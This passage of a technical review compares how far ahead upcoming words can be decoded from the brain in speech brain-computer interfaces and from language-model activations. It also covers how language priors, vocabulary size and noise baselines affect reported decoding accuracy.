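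The choice of layer matters too, because a probe in the wrong layer could miss information that is easy to read a few layers later. Pochinkov and colleagues swapped activations between two runs, a few layers at a time, and found that layers 25 to 35 of a 42-layer model had the most influence on the topic of the next paragraph, while the first 25 had almost none. Dong and colleagues found that the middle layers were best for predicting the length of an answer, and that later layers were best for predicting words that would appear in it.

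Researchers can at least try every layer and position of a language model, but they still have to decide what to look for. A probe for the next topic won't find a plan about something else. A negative result is more informative when the same decoder has found the same kind of information elsewhere in the same system, as Willett's classifier did with words in area 6v. Pochinkov's team looked for outlines at only one position, so they had no such comparison.

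## How far ahead the coming words can be read

The lead time of a decoded word is how long before its production a decoder can identify it. Researchers measure it in seconds or milliseconds for people and in tokens for language models. If a decoder identifies "cup" 300 milliseconds before T12 begins to attempt it, the lead time is 300 milliseconds. If a probe identifies "night" eight tokens before the model writes it, the lead time is eight tokens. In symbols,

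$$L = t_{\text{produced}} - t_{\text{decoded}}$$

where $t_{\text{produced}}$ is when production of the word begins and $t_{\text{decoded}}$ is the end of the data that the decoder used. The end matters because decoders often combine activity over a period. A decoder that uses one second of activity centred 300 milliseconds before a word has also used the first 200 milliseconds of the word itself, so it has no lead time.

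A decoder can arrive at the last word of "bring me the blue cup" in several situations that are easy to confuse:

- The person is already attempting the word, so the lead time is about zero.
- The person has prepared the word but hasn't started to say it. Their brain activity would be different if they had prepared "cub", and a decoder could tell the two apart in advance.
- The decoder has only predicted a likely word. "Cup" is a plausible word after "the blue", and a language model can work that out without any brain recording.

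The longest lead times can come from prediction, which provides no information about what this particular person will say. Only the middle case involves reading prepared words from the brain.

### Speech BCIs decode words while the person attempts them

At T12's pace of 62 words a minute, each word took her about 0.97 seconds, or twelve of the network's 80-millisecond steps. The network therefore received many sets of measurements while she attempted each word.

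Willett and colleagues gave T12 time to prepare each sentence, but their system started decoding only at the go cue, so it received no neural activity from before she began trying to speak. The words that appeared during her attempt were the language model's best guesses so far, and they could change until she finished.

The time at which the network outputs a phoneme is also a poor guide to when the brain activity first contained it. Connectionist temporal classification rewards the right sequence of phonemes whatever their timing, so the network can output a phoneme late, after more evidence has arrived. A short processing delay also doesn't show that speech can be read in advance. The voice system from the University of California, Davis, produces sound with a delay of only 10 milliseconds, but it can do this without predicting upcoming speech.

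Earlier work also found most of the usable signal during speech. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* reports on two people with paralysis, T5 and T8, who listened to a word or syllable and then said it. A classifier with 11 options, one of them silence, identified T5's words with 83.5% accuracy and T8's with 61.5%, compared with about 9% for guessing. With activity from the half second after the prompt instead, accuracy for words and syllables was only 11% to 17%. That part of motor cortex evidently held little information about a word until the person said it.

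### Words prepared before the go cue

In area 6v, by contrast, Willett and colleagues could already decode speech during the delay before the go cue. They used 100-millisecond windows to track how much each of T12's arrays revealed over the course of a trial, and the lower array had its clearest advantage during that delay. However, T12 had already seen on a screen what she was to say.

In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), members of the same group examined this delay in detail with T12 and Card's participant, using nonsense words such as "KahNahSH" and "NahNahSH". The participant heard a recording of the word, waited while a red square was on the screen, and attempted the word when the square turned green. The screen showed no text. For most analyses, the team used the last 0.8 seconds before the square turned green.

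The consonants came from a short list (K, N, SH and, for T12, T), and the vowel was always the same. Every consonant appeared in every position, in all combinations, and no sequence was more likely than another, so knowing the first consonant didn't help the decoder predict the third.

The team trained decoders to distinguish pairs of words that differed in one consonant. In both participants, the lower part of area 6v contained information about all three consonants before the attempt began, and so did area 55b in Card's participant. The third consonant was the fifth phoneme of the word, so the preparation went well beyond the first movement. Primary motor cortex and the upper part of 6v contained information about only the first two consonants.

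Krasa and colleagues then had T12 prepare sequences of three real words, made from "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in every combination. They scored the decoders by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a decoder ranks a random example of the right class above a random example of the wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Word in the sequence | AUC, lower part of 6v | AUC, upper part of 6v |
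|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Only the scores for the first word were reliably above chance. The other two words became easy to decode later, while T12 was attempting the sequence.

This limit depends at least partly on where a word ends, so the number of sounds alone cannot explain it. The team compared sequences with the same sounds but different word boundaries, such as "KahNahSHahKah" and "KahNah SHahKah". When T12 prepared a single long word, decoders could distinguish its later consonants with an AUC of 0.67, but the AUC was 0.09 lower when the same consonants belonged to a second word.

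Two findings make it more likely that this activity in area 6v was preparation for the next word rather than a memory of the recording. The last word T12 heard was the hardest to decode, but it should have been the easiest if the sound of the cue had simply lingered. Area 6v also revealed only the first word, although T12 had to remember all three to say them, so her memory for the rest was presumably somewhere else. A lingering sound would, however, explain why decoders that the team trained while T12 was listening also worked during the delay, with an AUC of 0.74, and during attempted speech.

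The brain as a whole may prepare more than one word at a time. People sometimes swap sounds between words, as when "crushing blow" comes out as "blushing crow". The "bl" of the second word must have been available before the speaker began the first. Each extra word in a prepared sequence also delays the start of speech by about 10 milliseconds, which suggests that people prepare some aspects of the whole sequence. Krasa and colleagues point to recent evidence that parts of area 55b represent several words or a sentence. They also note that ALS may have made T12 pause longer between words and so prepare each one separately.

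These experiments show that the brain can hold a word in readiness, but not how early the word would appear in ordinary speech. The experimenters choose how long the participant waits. If they doubled the delay and the activity persisted, the lead time would double too, with no change in how the person plans speech. A lead time of 800 milliseconds before the go cue, plus reaction time, therefore partly reflects the delay they chose.

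Researchers have also decoded prepared sounds from electrodes deeper in the brain. In *Transfer Learning via Distributed Brain Recordings Enables Reliable Speech Decoding*, Singh, Thomas and Li (2025) used stereo-electroencephalography, which records from thin probes surgically inserted into the brain, each with several contacts along its length. They decoded sequences of phonemes before and during articulation in a large group of participants performing a demanding speech task. Preparation can therefore be detected outside the small patches of cortex where T12 and Card's participant have their implants. But these participants, too, were performing a set speech task rather than having a conversation.

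### Words that speakers chose themselves

A better way to measure natural lead times is to let people choose their words. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues recorded single neurons in five people who were awake during surgery to implant a deep brain stimulator. The participants described pictures in sentences such as "The cat was chasing the mouse". The pictures and highlighting determined the content and the order, but the participants chose the words themselves.

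The researchers inserted a thin probe into the left frontal lobe of each of five participants and recorded 272 neurons in total while the participants said 4,263 words. In the half second before a word, the activity of 47% of the neurons was related to its phonemes. The researchers pooled the neurons from all participants and trained classifiers to predict features of the coming word. They then tested when each kind of feature was easiest to decode.

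| Feature of the coming word | Decoding peaked before the word by |
|---|---|
| Whether it has a prefix or suffix | 405 ms (standard error 67) |
| Which kinds of phoneme it contains | 195 ms (16) |
| Which common syllables it contains | 70 ms (62) |

A fluent speaker at 160 words a minute takes 375 milliseconds per word, so the earliest of these peaks is about one word ahead. Some information was available before the peaks, so they aren't upper limits on lead time. But the classifiers predicted properties of words, such as whether a word contained a sound made with the lips, not whole words.

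To test whether the activity was left over from the previous word, the researchers repeated the phoneme analysis without the cases in which the preceding word contained the phoneme they were decoding. The AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the full data. They also had three participants listen to words. Mostly different neurons responded to the phonemes people heard, and the researchers could not use those neurons to predict the phonemes people were about to say. These results are stronger evidence of preparation than the activity in T12's area 6v, where listening and preparing had much in common.

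Predictability is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decoding accuracy. Anyone who could see the picture and had heard "The cat was chasing the" would expect "mouse". The team compared its classifiers with chance, which ignores such expectations. The neurons may well have represented a word the speaker had already prepared, but comparing the classifiers with a predictor given only the picture and the preceding words could show how much of the accuracy required brain data.

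Typing is another way to study natural language production, because it avoids the electrical and movement artefacts that speech causes in recordings from outside the head. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, recorded 35 skilled typists with magnetoencephalography and electroencephalography as they typed sentences. Before each word, information about the context rose and fell first, then information about the word, then its syllables, and finally its letters. Broad information about a word therefore appears earlier than the details needed to produce it.

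The order differs slightly from that in the surgical recordings, where phonemes peaked before syllables. Speakers may retrieve a word's sounds and then group them into syllables, as some theories of speech propose, whereas typists have to divide syllables into letters. The estimate for spoken syllables is also imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues found that each kind of information lasted long enough for successive items to overlap; for example, traces of one letter were still present when traces of the next appeared. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a similar overlap between planning, carrying out and monitoring speech. A decoder that detects "cup" in such a signal must therefore also distinguish whether the word is coming next, in progress or just finished.

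### Later tokens in a single vector

Researchers began looking for a language model's upcoming words in its activations well before the recent work on rhymes. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the vector at one position in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, contained information about tokens beyond the next one.

One example in "Future Lens" is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". The researchers took the vector at "in" and inserted it into a second run of the model with an unrelated prompt. If the second run also produced "New York City", the vector must have carried information about those words. To make the information easier to extract, they trained a prompt made of ten vectors instead of ordinary words.

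At the best layer, the second run matched the original model's choice for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used counts of token pairs. The trained prompt, which used the model itself to recover the information, did much better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers. At a middle layer, the probes' accuracy was mostly between 20% and 30%, depending on the type of token.

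In Pal and colleagues' test, the second run receives the original tokens in between as well as the vector, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". The 48% is therefore not the accuracy of predicting text from the vector alone. The team also used only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable text.

Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the continuation was. The trained prompt matched the model's prediction 26% of the time when the model was less than 30% confident in it, and 95% of the time when the model was more than 90% confident. In one example, the vector at the end of "Marty McFly from" revealed "Back to the Future", a title that many readers could also supply. The experiment showed that one vector can contain information about several coming tokens, but it covered only three tokens beyond the next one and didn't show that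 the model had prepared them.

### Information stored for later and information useful now

A vector might contain information about later tokens for two reasons. First, information that helps predict the next token may also help predict later ones. When a model reads "pour the tea into the", information about tea helps it predict "cup" now and may help it predict "saucer" later. Second, the model could compute something that doesn't help predict the next token because the result will help with later ones.

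Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first possibility "breadcrumbs" and the second "pre-caching". A probe could detect "saucer" early in either case, so to separate the two, the researchers changed how they trained the models.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct tokens low probabilities. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$, the training signal is

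$$\sum_i \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at each position. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at one position to help with later ones. "Myopic" training omits the $j > i$ terms. A myopic model can still use the results of its earlier computations, but it is never trained to prepare anything in advance.

The researchers first checked that their method could detect pre-caching. They invented a task in which a model receives numbers one at a time and sometimes has to add up the sines of the previous ten. Computing each number's sine as it arrives makes this much easier, although the result is useless for the output at that position. Ordinary models learned to do this and had errors of 0.003 to 0.096. Myopic models had errors of about 1 or more, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

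Results on natural text were very different. The team trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design on 64-token passages. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A third model, which couldn't use earlier positions at all, had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. Most of what this small model carried forward was useful at the time it was computed.

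That conclusion doesn't extend to large models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, starting from versions already trained in the ordinary way, and found that the disadvantage of myopic training increased with model size. Today's leading models are far larger, so pre-caching may now account for much more of what probes can read.

### How far ahead the information extends

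Ma and Rui measured how quickly information about the exact upcoming tokens disappears with distance. They had three language models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and distance to predict the token the model wrote that many positions later. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's five most probable.

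The probes' accuracy fell steadily as they predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, probes on every layer tested did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token is. With about 21,000 test tokens, even a difference of one or two percentage points should have been detectable.

The models' activations may hold more information about the coming words than these probes could read. The researchers trained the probes on only 1,000 passages, and a linear probe misses information that isn't encoded linearly. The probes also had to predict exact tokens, and activations may encode the subject of the coming text without encoding which word will come eighth. Pochinkov's team, for instance, could often decode the subject of an entire paragraph from the activations at the break before it.

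How far ahead a word can be read also depends on the type of text. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the break predicted it much better than they predicted the eighth token of ordinary text. A rhyme restricts the choice of a word several tokens ahead, which ordinary prose rarely does.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared such tasks without training probes to predict tokens. They trained small models of their own and compressed the activations from before the output into a single code from a fixed list. They did the same for the last-layer vector that determines each later token. The mutual information between the two codes measures how much one reveals about the other:

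$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ is the code for the earlier activations, $B$ is the code for the later vector, and $p$ gives the frequencies of the codes and of their combinations. If $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, the result is zero. The team divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the values can be used to compare distances within a task but don't measure accuracy.

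In one task, the models continued sentences in an invented language whose rules mostly concern nearby symbols. Ten tokens after the first output token, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value. It dropped about as fast in a model with 300 million parameters.

The other task was to write a route from point 1 to point 2 in a network of numbered points, given a list of the connections in random order. If the list included 1–17, 17–13 and 13–2, for instance, a correct answer was "1 17 13 2". In this task, the amount of information about later points stayed high. On short routes, the earlier activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the destination, as a person might.

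The prompt listed all the connections, so the activations could contain information about later points simply because the model had read the list, but another result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. When a model wrote one correct route, its earlier activations contained more information about the other correct route than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones in models with ordinary training. Storing the list wouldn't obviously produce this difference, so the models had probably begun to work out which connections led to the destination.

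Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens at once, but this changed the results only slightly. The task mattered much more, with the same type of model retaining very different amounts of information about later tokens in the two tasks. A single number for how far ahead a model plans would hide this difference.

### Why seconds and tokens don't convert

The 405 milliseconds from the surgical recordings cannot be compared directly with the eight tokens at which the probes failed. If every token were a whole word, eight tokens would take T12 nearly eight seconds to attempt and a fluent speaker about three. But some tokens are only parts of words or punctuation marks, and these durations are based on human speaking rates, which don't describe how a model works.

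The time a model needs to write eight tokens depends on its hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. Chips twice as fast would halve the lead time in seconds without changing the activations. A person who pauses for a second can use it to prepare the next word, but a language model does no computation between tokens. It has a fixed amount of processing per token, as Wu and colleagues point out, and gets more only by processing more tokens.

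Measuring the distance in words would remove some of these differences, but the results still wouldn't be directly comparable. Krasa's team distinguished three known words in a balanced experiment, which can be done with a much weaker signal than choosing from a model's entire vocabulary, as Ma and Rui's probes had to do.

A better comparison would be how much the recording or activations add to what one could predict without them, measured separately at each distance:

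$$G(k) = A_{\text{signal}}(k) - A_{\text{text}}(k)$$

Here $k$ is the distance in tokens or milliseconds, $A_{\text{signal}}$ is the accuracy of a decoder that uses the brain recording or activations as well as the text so far, and $A_{\text{text}}$ is the accuracy of a text-only baseline. The lead time is then the largest distance at which $G(k)$ is reliably above zero. The curve also shows where the decoder is most useful, as in this invented example:

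| Distance | Decoder with activations | Text-only baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 4 tokens | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 8 tokens | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

The decoder is most accurate when predicting one token ahead, but most of that accuracy can be achieved from the text alone. The activations add the most at four tokens ahead and nothing at eight.

For a person, the baseline predictor should have the words so far and any picture or list of options, but not the cue for that trial. Krasa's balanced sequences made this simple, because a predictor without the cue could only guess. For a language model, researchers would have to specify how powerful the baseline is, since a copy of the same model could continue the text. They would also need to include unpredictable passages, which Pal's team largely left out. Finally, they would need to state whether a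 correct answer means the exact token, a match among five guesses, or only the right subject.

Most existing results use weaker comparisons. Pal's baseline used token pairs, Ma and Rui's used token frequencies, and the surgical study compared its classifiers with chance. Stronger baselines could shrink all the gains at short distances. At eight tokens, Ma and Rui's probes did only as well as token frequencies, so a stronger baseline wouldn't reveal a gain there.

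## How vocabulary size and language priors shape speech BCI accuracy

Most speech BCIs use a language model to help choose the words they print, so they have something like a text-only baseline built in. A low word error rate can come from good neural evidence or from good guesses about English. A small vocabulary makes words easier both to identify from neural activity and to guess.

### Weighing neural evidence against the prior

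Systems such as T12's choose a sentence by adding two scores. In symbols,

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \left[ \log p(x \mid w) + \alpha \log p(w) \right]$$

where $w$ is a candidate sentence, $x$ is the neural recording and $\hat{w}$ is the sentence that the system prints. The first term, $p(x \mid w)$, is how probable the recording would be if the person were trying to say $w$. In practice, the phoneme network's probabilities stand in for it. The second term, $p(w)$, is the language prior, or how likely the sentence is as English. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the prior counts.

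With $\alpha = 1$, this is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, the same combination that Tang's team used for fMRI. Developers usually adjust the weight because neither score is a perfectly accurate probability. For example, in *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) ranked candidate sentences by a weighted combination of three scores. Two measured how well a sentence fitted the decoded phonemes, and the third came from a language model. The team chose the weights that worked best on validation data.

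Here is an invented example. Someone who owns a toy bear tries to say "bring me the blue cub". The neural evidence favours "cub" over "cup" by 3 to 1, which means that the recording is three times as probable if the person is attempting "cub". The language model, however, gives "cup" 20 times the probability of "cub" in this sentence. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds in favour of "cup" are

$$20 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 6.7 \text{ to } 1, \quad \text{or a probability of } \frac{6.7}{7.7} \approx 87\%$$

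The decoder wrongly prints "cup" with 87% confidence. From its language prior alone, without the brain recording, its confidence would have been 95%. The recording was therefore evidence against "cup", but the user sees only an ordinary English sentence.

If the prior is accurate for this user, "cup" will be right in 87% of such cases, and always printing "cub" would cause many more errors. But in the other 13%, the user always wants the rarer word, "cub".

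Any of three changes could make the decoder print "cub". The first is a weight below about 0.37, though this would cause more errors on common words. The second is a language model that uses the earlier conversation as context. If the user had just been talking about toy bears, the prior odds might be only 2 to 1 in favour of "cup", and "cub" would win with a probability of 60%. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) makes a similar point, that knowing the topic gives a decoder a better prior. T12's trigram model had too little context for this. The third is stronger neural evidence. Three independent pieces at 3 to 1 each would combine to 27 to 1, enough to outweigh the original prior.

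Real systems have more trouble with rare words. *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* (Huang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined both ordinary speech recognition and brain-to-text decoders, the best of which had a word error rate of 4.2%. In every model, accuracy differed significantly between frequent, infrequent and rare words. The language prior is probably one cause. The phoneme network may also be worse at rare words, since Card and colleagues found that their participant's decoder was more accurate on words that had appeared more often in its training data.

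### Fifty words or 125,000

The more words a decoder has to choose from, the more information it needs to identify each one. If all $N$ words are equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. That is about 5.6 bits for 50 words and 16.9 bits for 125,000. Words aren't equally likely in real sentences, so a decoder with a good language model needs fewer bits from the brain.

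Willett and colleagues tested T12 with both vocabularies:

| Vocabulary and way of speaking | Phoneme error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words, vocalised | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| 50 words, mouthed | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| 125,000 words, vocalised | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| 125,000 words, mouthed | 20.9% | 24.7% |

For vocalised speech, the phoneme network's error rate was slightly higher on those days' 50-word tests than on the large-vocabulary tests, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (19.6% to 23.2% against 18.6% to 20.9%). Yet the word error rate was 2.6 times as high with the large vocabulary. The difference must have arisen after the phoneme network, when the system turned phonemes into words.

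This step corrects many phoneme errors, as a rough calculation shows. "Bring me the blue cup" averages 2.8 phonemes per word. If one phoneme in five is wrong and the errors are independent, nearly half of words that length will contain an error. T12's system still got about three quarters of the words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With a 50-word vocabulary, it can correct more errors because few of the words sound alike. If the list contains "cup" but not "cub", the system can still choose "cup" after mistaking the P for a B.

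The two tests also used different sentences, with those for the 50-word vocabulary taken from an earlier BCI study and those for the large vocabulary from a collection of telephone conversations. To separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the sentences, Willett's team re-decoded the network's output for the 50-word test with larger and larger vocabularies. Only vocabularies of about 50 to 100 words kept the large advantage in accuracy, and the word error rate levelled off at around 1,000 words. Limiting a user to 1,000 words would therefore exclude most English words for almost no gain in accuracy.

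This is surprising if one counts only bits, since going from 50 words to 1,000 adds 4.3 bits and going from 1,000 to 125,000 adds another 7. The extra words probably cause little trouble because they are rare, so the language model seldom ranks them above the right word. But the test sentences contained only the original 50 words, so the curve shows how little a large vocabulary interferes with recognising common words and can't show how well the decoder would recognise rare ones.

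Vocabulary size also matters when comparing systems. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists results from three other implants, which record from the brain's surface. Moses and colleagues (2021) used 50 words, Silva and colleagues (2024) used 178 words in English and Spanish, and Metzger and colleagues (2023) used 1,024. Their word error rates are medians, while Willett's is an overall rate.

| System | Permitted words | Bits if equally likely | Word error rate |
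|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues | 50 | 5.6 | 25.6% |
| Silva and colleagues | 178 | 7.5 | 25.0% |
| Metzger and colleagues | 1,024 | 10.0 | 25.5% |
| Willett and colleagues | 125,000 | 16.9 | 23.8% |

The four rates are almost the same, although the systems had very different vocabulary sizes. Moses's system also depended heavily on its language prior: according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, the language model cut its median word error rate by 35 percentage points, which implies a rate of about 60% without it. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 18.5% for Metzger's system, close to T12's 19.7%. With similar phoneme accuracy, the two systems had similar word error rates, even though Metzger's used a vocabulary of 1,024 words and T12's used 125,000. This fits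 the levelling off in Willett's curve, although the participants, sentences and language models were all different.

Another problem with word error rates from a small vocabulary is that researchers usually calculate them only for sentences the system can produce. If the 50 permitted words make up half of what someone wants to say, a perfect decoder would have a word error rate of zero on the test sentences but could not produce the other half of that person's words. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jones, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the missing words, called open-vocabulary mutual information. It is the amount of information a decoder conveys about the intended word, given how often the user is likely to want each word, including unsupported ones.

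The measure can be used to compare a small, accurate vocabulary with a large, less accurate one. The result depends on what the user is expected to talk about, since a list of care requests covers much of a conversation with a nurse but little of a work meeting. Jones found that choosing the vocabulary to maximise this measure improved accuracy by up to 16.3% in relative terms across three kinds of speech.

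### Better language models and stronger signals

Willett's team also replaced T12's language model after the experiment and decoded the same recordings again. The word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4%, while the phoneme error rate stayed at 19.7%. The new language model eliminated about a quarter of the word errors without any change in how the network decoded her brain activity.

When the team tested on sentences recorded closer in time to the training sentences, the word error rate fell to 11.8% and the phoneme error rate to 17.0%. Word errors fell by about a third, even though phoneme errors fell only modestly. One likely reason is that a language model can correct an isolated mistake more easily than several mistakes in neighbouring words.

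Doubling the number of electrodes cuts the word error rate by about 43%, compared with about a quarter for the better language model. If the trend continued beyond T12's 128 electrodes, 256 electrodes would lower the error rate from 23.8% to about 14%, and 512 would lower it to about 8%. Willett and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far the trend will continue.

Card's participant, who has 256 electrodes, did better than this projection. On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, his word error rate with a 50-word vocabulary was 0.44%. On the second day it was zero with 50 words and 9.8% with 125,000 (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 16.0%). With the larger vocabulary, it fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session and averaged 2.5% over the last five evaluation sessions, more than eight months after surgery.

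Expanding the vocabulary from 50 words to 125,000 raised the word error rate by nearly 15 percentage points for T12 and by about 10 for Card's participant on the second day. By the later sessions with Card's participant, the increase could have been at most 2.5 points, even if decoding with 50 words was still perfect. As in the example of "cub", a prior that favours the wrong word matters less when the neural evidence is strong.

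The two participants differed in more than electrode count. Card's system used three language models, and its participant attempted about 32 words a minute, half of T12's pace, so his decoder received about twice as many measurements per word. The fall in his own error rate from 9.8% to 2.5% is easier to interpret. Card's team links it to more training data and better ways of using it, both of which help the system read his neural activity.

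The best results have continued to improve, partly through software alone. *Brain-to-Text ’25* (Endemann, 2025) reports that on the public benchmark that uses T12's recordings, the baseline system has a word error rate of 9.7% and the winner of the 2024 competition reached 5.8%. T12's system had an error rate of 23.8% in real time, with the same electrodes. However, the competitors could process each recording after it was complete and didn't have to show words while she was speaking.

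On the successor benchmark, which uses data from Card's participant, a version of BIT that passes its output to a separate language model has a word error rate of 1.76%, according to Wizwand's *Brain-to-Text on Brain-to-Text 2025 (hold-out set)*. A version that Zhang's team trained as a single network had a rate of 7.76%. Constantin reports that the University of California, Davis implant has been 99% accurate in everyday use.

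### Decoding without a separate language model

The final text depends on both the neural decoder and the prior, so the system with the lowest word error rate may not decode neural activity most accurately. Olak and colleagues achieved a phoneme error rate of 14.3% on T12's recordings, lower than the 15.3% of the system with the 5.8% word error rate. But their word error rate was 25.6%, or 19.4% after they ranked candidate sentences with the blended score. The other system made less than a third as many word errors because it combined several decoders and relied more heavily on language models.

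Olak's team therefore treats the phoneme error rate as the more direct measure of what a decoder gets from neural activity. Even this measure isn't pure, because their network predicts each phoneme partly from the phonemes it has already produced and so can learn which sounds tend to follow one another in English.

The character decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* uses no external language model and takes the most probable character at each step. On 1,426 validation sentences from Card's participant, its character error rate (the equivalent of word error rate for letters, spaces and punctuation) was 23.8%, compared with 30.0% for a simpler baseline. This isn't comparable to T12's 23.8% word error rate with a 125,000-word vocabulary, because a single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

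In one example, the participant attempted "I like to enjoy my life in the country", and the decoder printed "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry". The character error rate was 10%, but three of the nine words were wrong, a word error rate of 33%. A language model could probably have corrected all three. In another example, "Some new types of furniture" became "Thon ne lases are pier", with a character error rate of 64%, which is too garbled for any language model to reliably recover the original.

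The ten most common substitutions all replaced a space with a letter or a letter with a space. Neural activity may contain only weak evidence of word boundaries, which a dictionary would help locate. The error rate rose from about 10% in early sessions to 40–45% in late ones, so the 23.8% average covers very different levels of performance.

Decoding without an external language model doesn't entirely remove the language prior. The network learned from about 8,000 English sentences, and misspellings such as "enjoe" show that it picked up something about English spelling. Olak and colleagues gave their system a word decoder already trained on other English text, and it did about as well as one that started from random values. This suggests that the system also learned much of what it needed from the sentences in the BCI dataset.

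A reader can also tell that "Thon ne lases are pier" is wrong. A strong language model would probably have replaced it with a fluent sentence, and the reader would not have known that the decoding had failed.

### Fluent sentences from noise

Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language models can hide neural errors behind plausible text, and that a decoder's fluent output may go beyond what the signal supports. They consider a plausible word with a different meaning a worse error than a word that sounds like the intended one. Readers can often guess the intended word from a similar-sounding one, but they may not notice when a plausible substitute changes the message.

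*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used design for turning EEG into text. The data came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles while an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. For each word, an encoder received 840 numbers summarising the EEG, and a language model called BART turned the encoder's output into a sentence.

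The team trained the system either on real EEG or on random numbers, then tested each version on both. They also examined teacher forcing, in which the system receives the correct previous words whenever it predicts the next one. Developers often use teacher forcing in training, but earlier studies had also used it in testing, when a real user would have no correct text to supply. The word error rates for one combination of reading tasks were:

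| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 78.1% | 108.4% |
| EEG | Random numbers | 78.1% | 108.3% |
| Random numbers | EEG | 78.1% | 111.0% |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 78.1% | 111.0% |

With teacher forcing, the brain data made no difference, so the system was in effect a text-only baseline that predicted each word from the correct words before it. Without teacher forcing, every version did worse than a decoder that outputs nothing, which would have a 100% error rate. The versions trained on EEG did slightly better than those trained on random numbers, even when the test input was random, so they can't have been decoding words from the EEG.

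Without teacher forcing, the system produced sentences that looked fine, but many began with "He was", whatever the person was reading. When a reader saw a film review, it printed "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". Two other language models gave similar results, though one of them, T5, sometimes scored slightly better with real EEG. The gap was small and varied between datasets.

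A later study by the same group, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), found that many EEG-to-text models did at least as well on noise as on EEG. The group's *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) recommends comparing every model with a noise baseline, testing without teacher forcing, and reporting confidence intervals. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) found that several prominent systems still depended on teacher forcing in tests and produced nothing useful without it.

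*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) tested three models with noise in place of EEG. An earlier model scored exactly the same as it had with real EEG, while the new model, SEMKEY, scored lower. This shows that SEMKEY uses the recording, but not that it reads words from it. Random noise differs from EEG in almost every way, so a decoder that had learned only to recognise the reader or the type of text could also do worse.

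A better control uses real brain activity that belongs to different words. In *Brain-to-text* (2015), an early study of speech decoding from electrodes on the brain's surface, Herff and colleagues shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The shifted recordings kept all the usual properties of brain activity but no longer matched the words. The dictionary and language model were unchanged, so any remaining accuracy must have come from the prior.

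Other controls replace only the evidence that passes from the neural decoder to the language model. *Brain-CLIPLM*, which builds sentences around keywords decoded from EEG, did better with those keywords than with random ones. However, part of the difference may arise because random keywords mislead the language model. *EEGHyena2* (2026) partly avoids this problem by substituting average evidence from the training set, which retains general tendencies but contains nothing about the particular sentence. The decoded text then overlapped less with the correct text, although its length was similar.

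The results suggest that EEG contributes something, though probably not much. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes a decoder that receives no text. Some of its apparent accuracy came from word position, because different words are common at different points in a sentence. After the researchers corrected for this, the signal for the current word added about 5 to 7.5 percentage points.

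The evidence for decoding speech from T12's implant is much stronger than for the EEG systems. Willett's network often produced sensible phoneme sequences before a language model was applied, which the team takes as evidence that its results don't depend too heavily on the prior. Most of the EEG systems also used recordings of people reading sentences, whereas T12 was attempting to speak, so those systems' failures are weak evidence about implants in motor cortex.

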